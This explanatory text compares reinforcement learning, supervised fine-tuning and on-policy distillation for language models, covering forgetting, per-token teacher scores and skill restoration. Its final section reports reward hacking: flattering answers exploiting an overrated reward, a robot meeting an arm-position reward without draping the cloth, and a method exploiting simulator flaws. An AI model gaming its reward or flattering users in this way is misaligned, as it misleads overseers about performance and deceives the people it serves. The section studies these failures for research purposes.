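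Reinforcement learning does not need a reward model when outcomes can be checked. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* quotes results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition after learning from a stronger model's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. ECHO adds a second task to reinforcement learning, predicting a terminal's output, while *Early Experience* uses prediction before reinforcement learning starts.

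### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot policy to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and reinforcement learning had no imitation penalty. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on older tasks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

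The researchers found that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's behaviour on the new task. In a small test, a network had to label images of digits, and any even label counted as correct for an image of an even digit. Suppose the original network gives an image a 60% probability of being a 4, 20% of being an 8 and 20% of being odd. Reinforcement learning can earn the full reward by raising the probabilities of 4 and 8 to 75% and 25%. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even digit 0 forces a much larger change.

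When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels that stayed as close as possible to the network's original behaviour, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore matters more than the algorithm. This helps to explain why *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that, with suitable data, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can generalise as well as reinforcement learning or better, contrary to the common view that it merely memorises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that some influential comparisons used short training runs or answers without detailed reasoning.

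*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can narrow the range of solutions a model tries, as it apparently did with AlphaGo's moves. It also does not always prevent forgetting, as the Minecraft agent trained without a penalty shows.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation combines the detailed feedback of imitation with practice on the learner's own attempts. The student model writes its own answer, and a teacher model scores each token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the score as

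Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token the student wrote and both probabilities depend on the text before it. If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is 0.47. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration for on-policy distillation. Both methods use a demonstrator's feedback on situations the learner has reached. In DAgger, the demonstrator supplies the right action, while in the most common form of on-policy distillation, a teacher model only scores the action the learner took. The teacher model can score a whole answer in one pass, which costs far less than asking a person.

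In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that they would melt. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the earlier text. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains that the usual token-by-token method is short-sighted because it ignores how each token affects the scores of later ones.

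For the Qwen3 model, on-policy distillation scored 74.4% on the mathematics competition after 1,800 processor hours, while reinforcement learning scored lower with ten times as many hours. But distillation requires a teacher that already has the skill. Thinking Machines Lab also trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach the original version, which caught up in one-seventh to one-tenth as many training steps. Much of the reinforcement learning had apparently gone into finding a good strategy rather than learning to carry it out.

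The method can also restore skills a model has forgotten. Training a model on a company's documents raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. Mixing in ordinary conversations gave 36% on the document questions and 79% on following instructions. When the original model then served as the teacher, the scores rose to 41% and 83%.

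A student trained only to match its teacher also learns the teacher's mistakes. LMSYS (2026) describes software that can add the teacher's scores to a task reward, so the student can also be rewarded for answers that work better than the teacher's.

### When the reward is wrong

An inferred reward can contain errors that matter only once an agent trains on it. Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's answers flatters the reader, and the reward model overrates those answers by 3 points while scoring all others equally. If the score replaces the advantage in the formula for the imitation penalty, flattering answers rise to 2% of the total when β = 1 and to 99% when β = 0.25. A stronger penalty (a larger β) reduces this effect but also limits genuine improvement.

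Handwritten rewards have the same weakness. Singh describes a robot that had to drape a cloth over a box but whose reward depended only on the position of its arm. It moved the arm to the right place without draping the cloth. With a reward learned from camera images, it succeeded. During training, the robot regularly asked a person whether new images showed success, so the person could correct the reward in situations the policy had just begun to reach.

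Even a correct test of success can reward the wrong behaviour if the simulator is inaccurate. In a simulated door-opening task, Dodeja and colleagues found that a competing method reached 100% success by exploiting the simulator with movements that would not work on a real robot. Their method, Q2RL, had a lower success rate of 87%, but it stayed closer to the human demonstrations, and the robot hand grasped the handle before opening the door.
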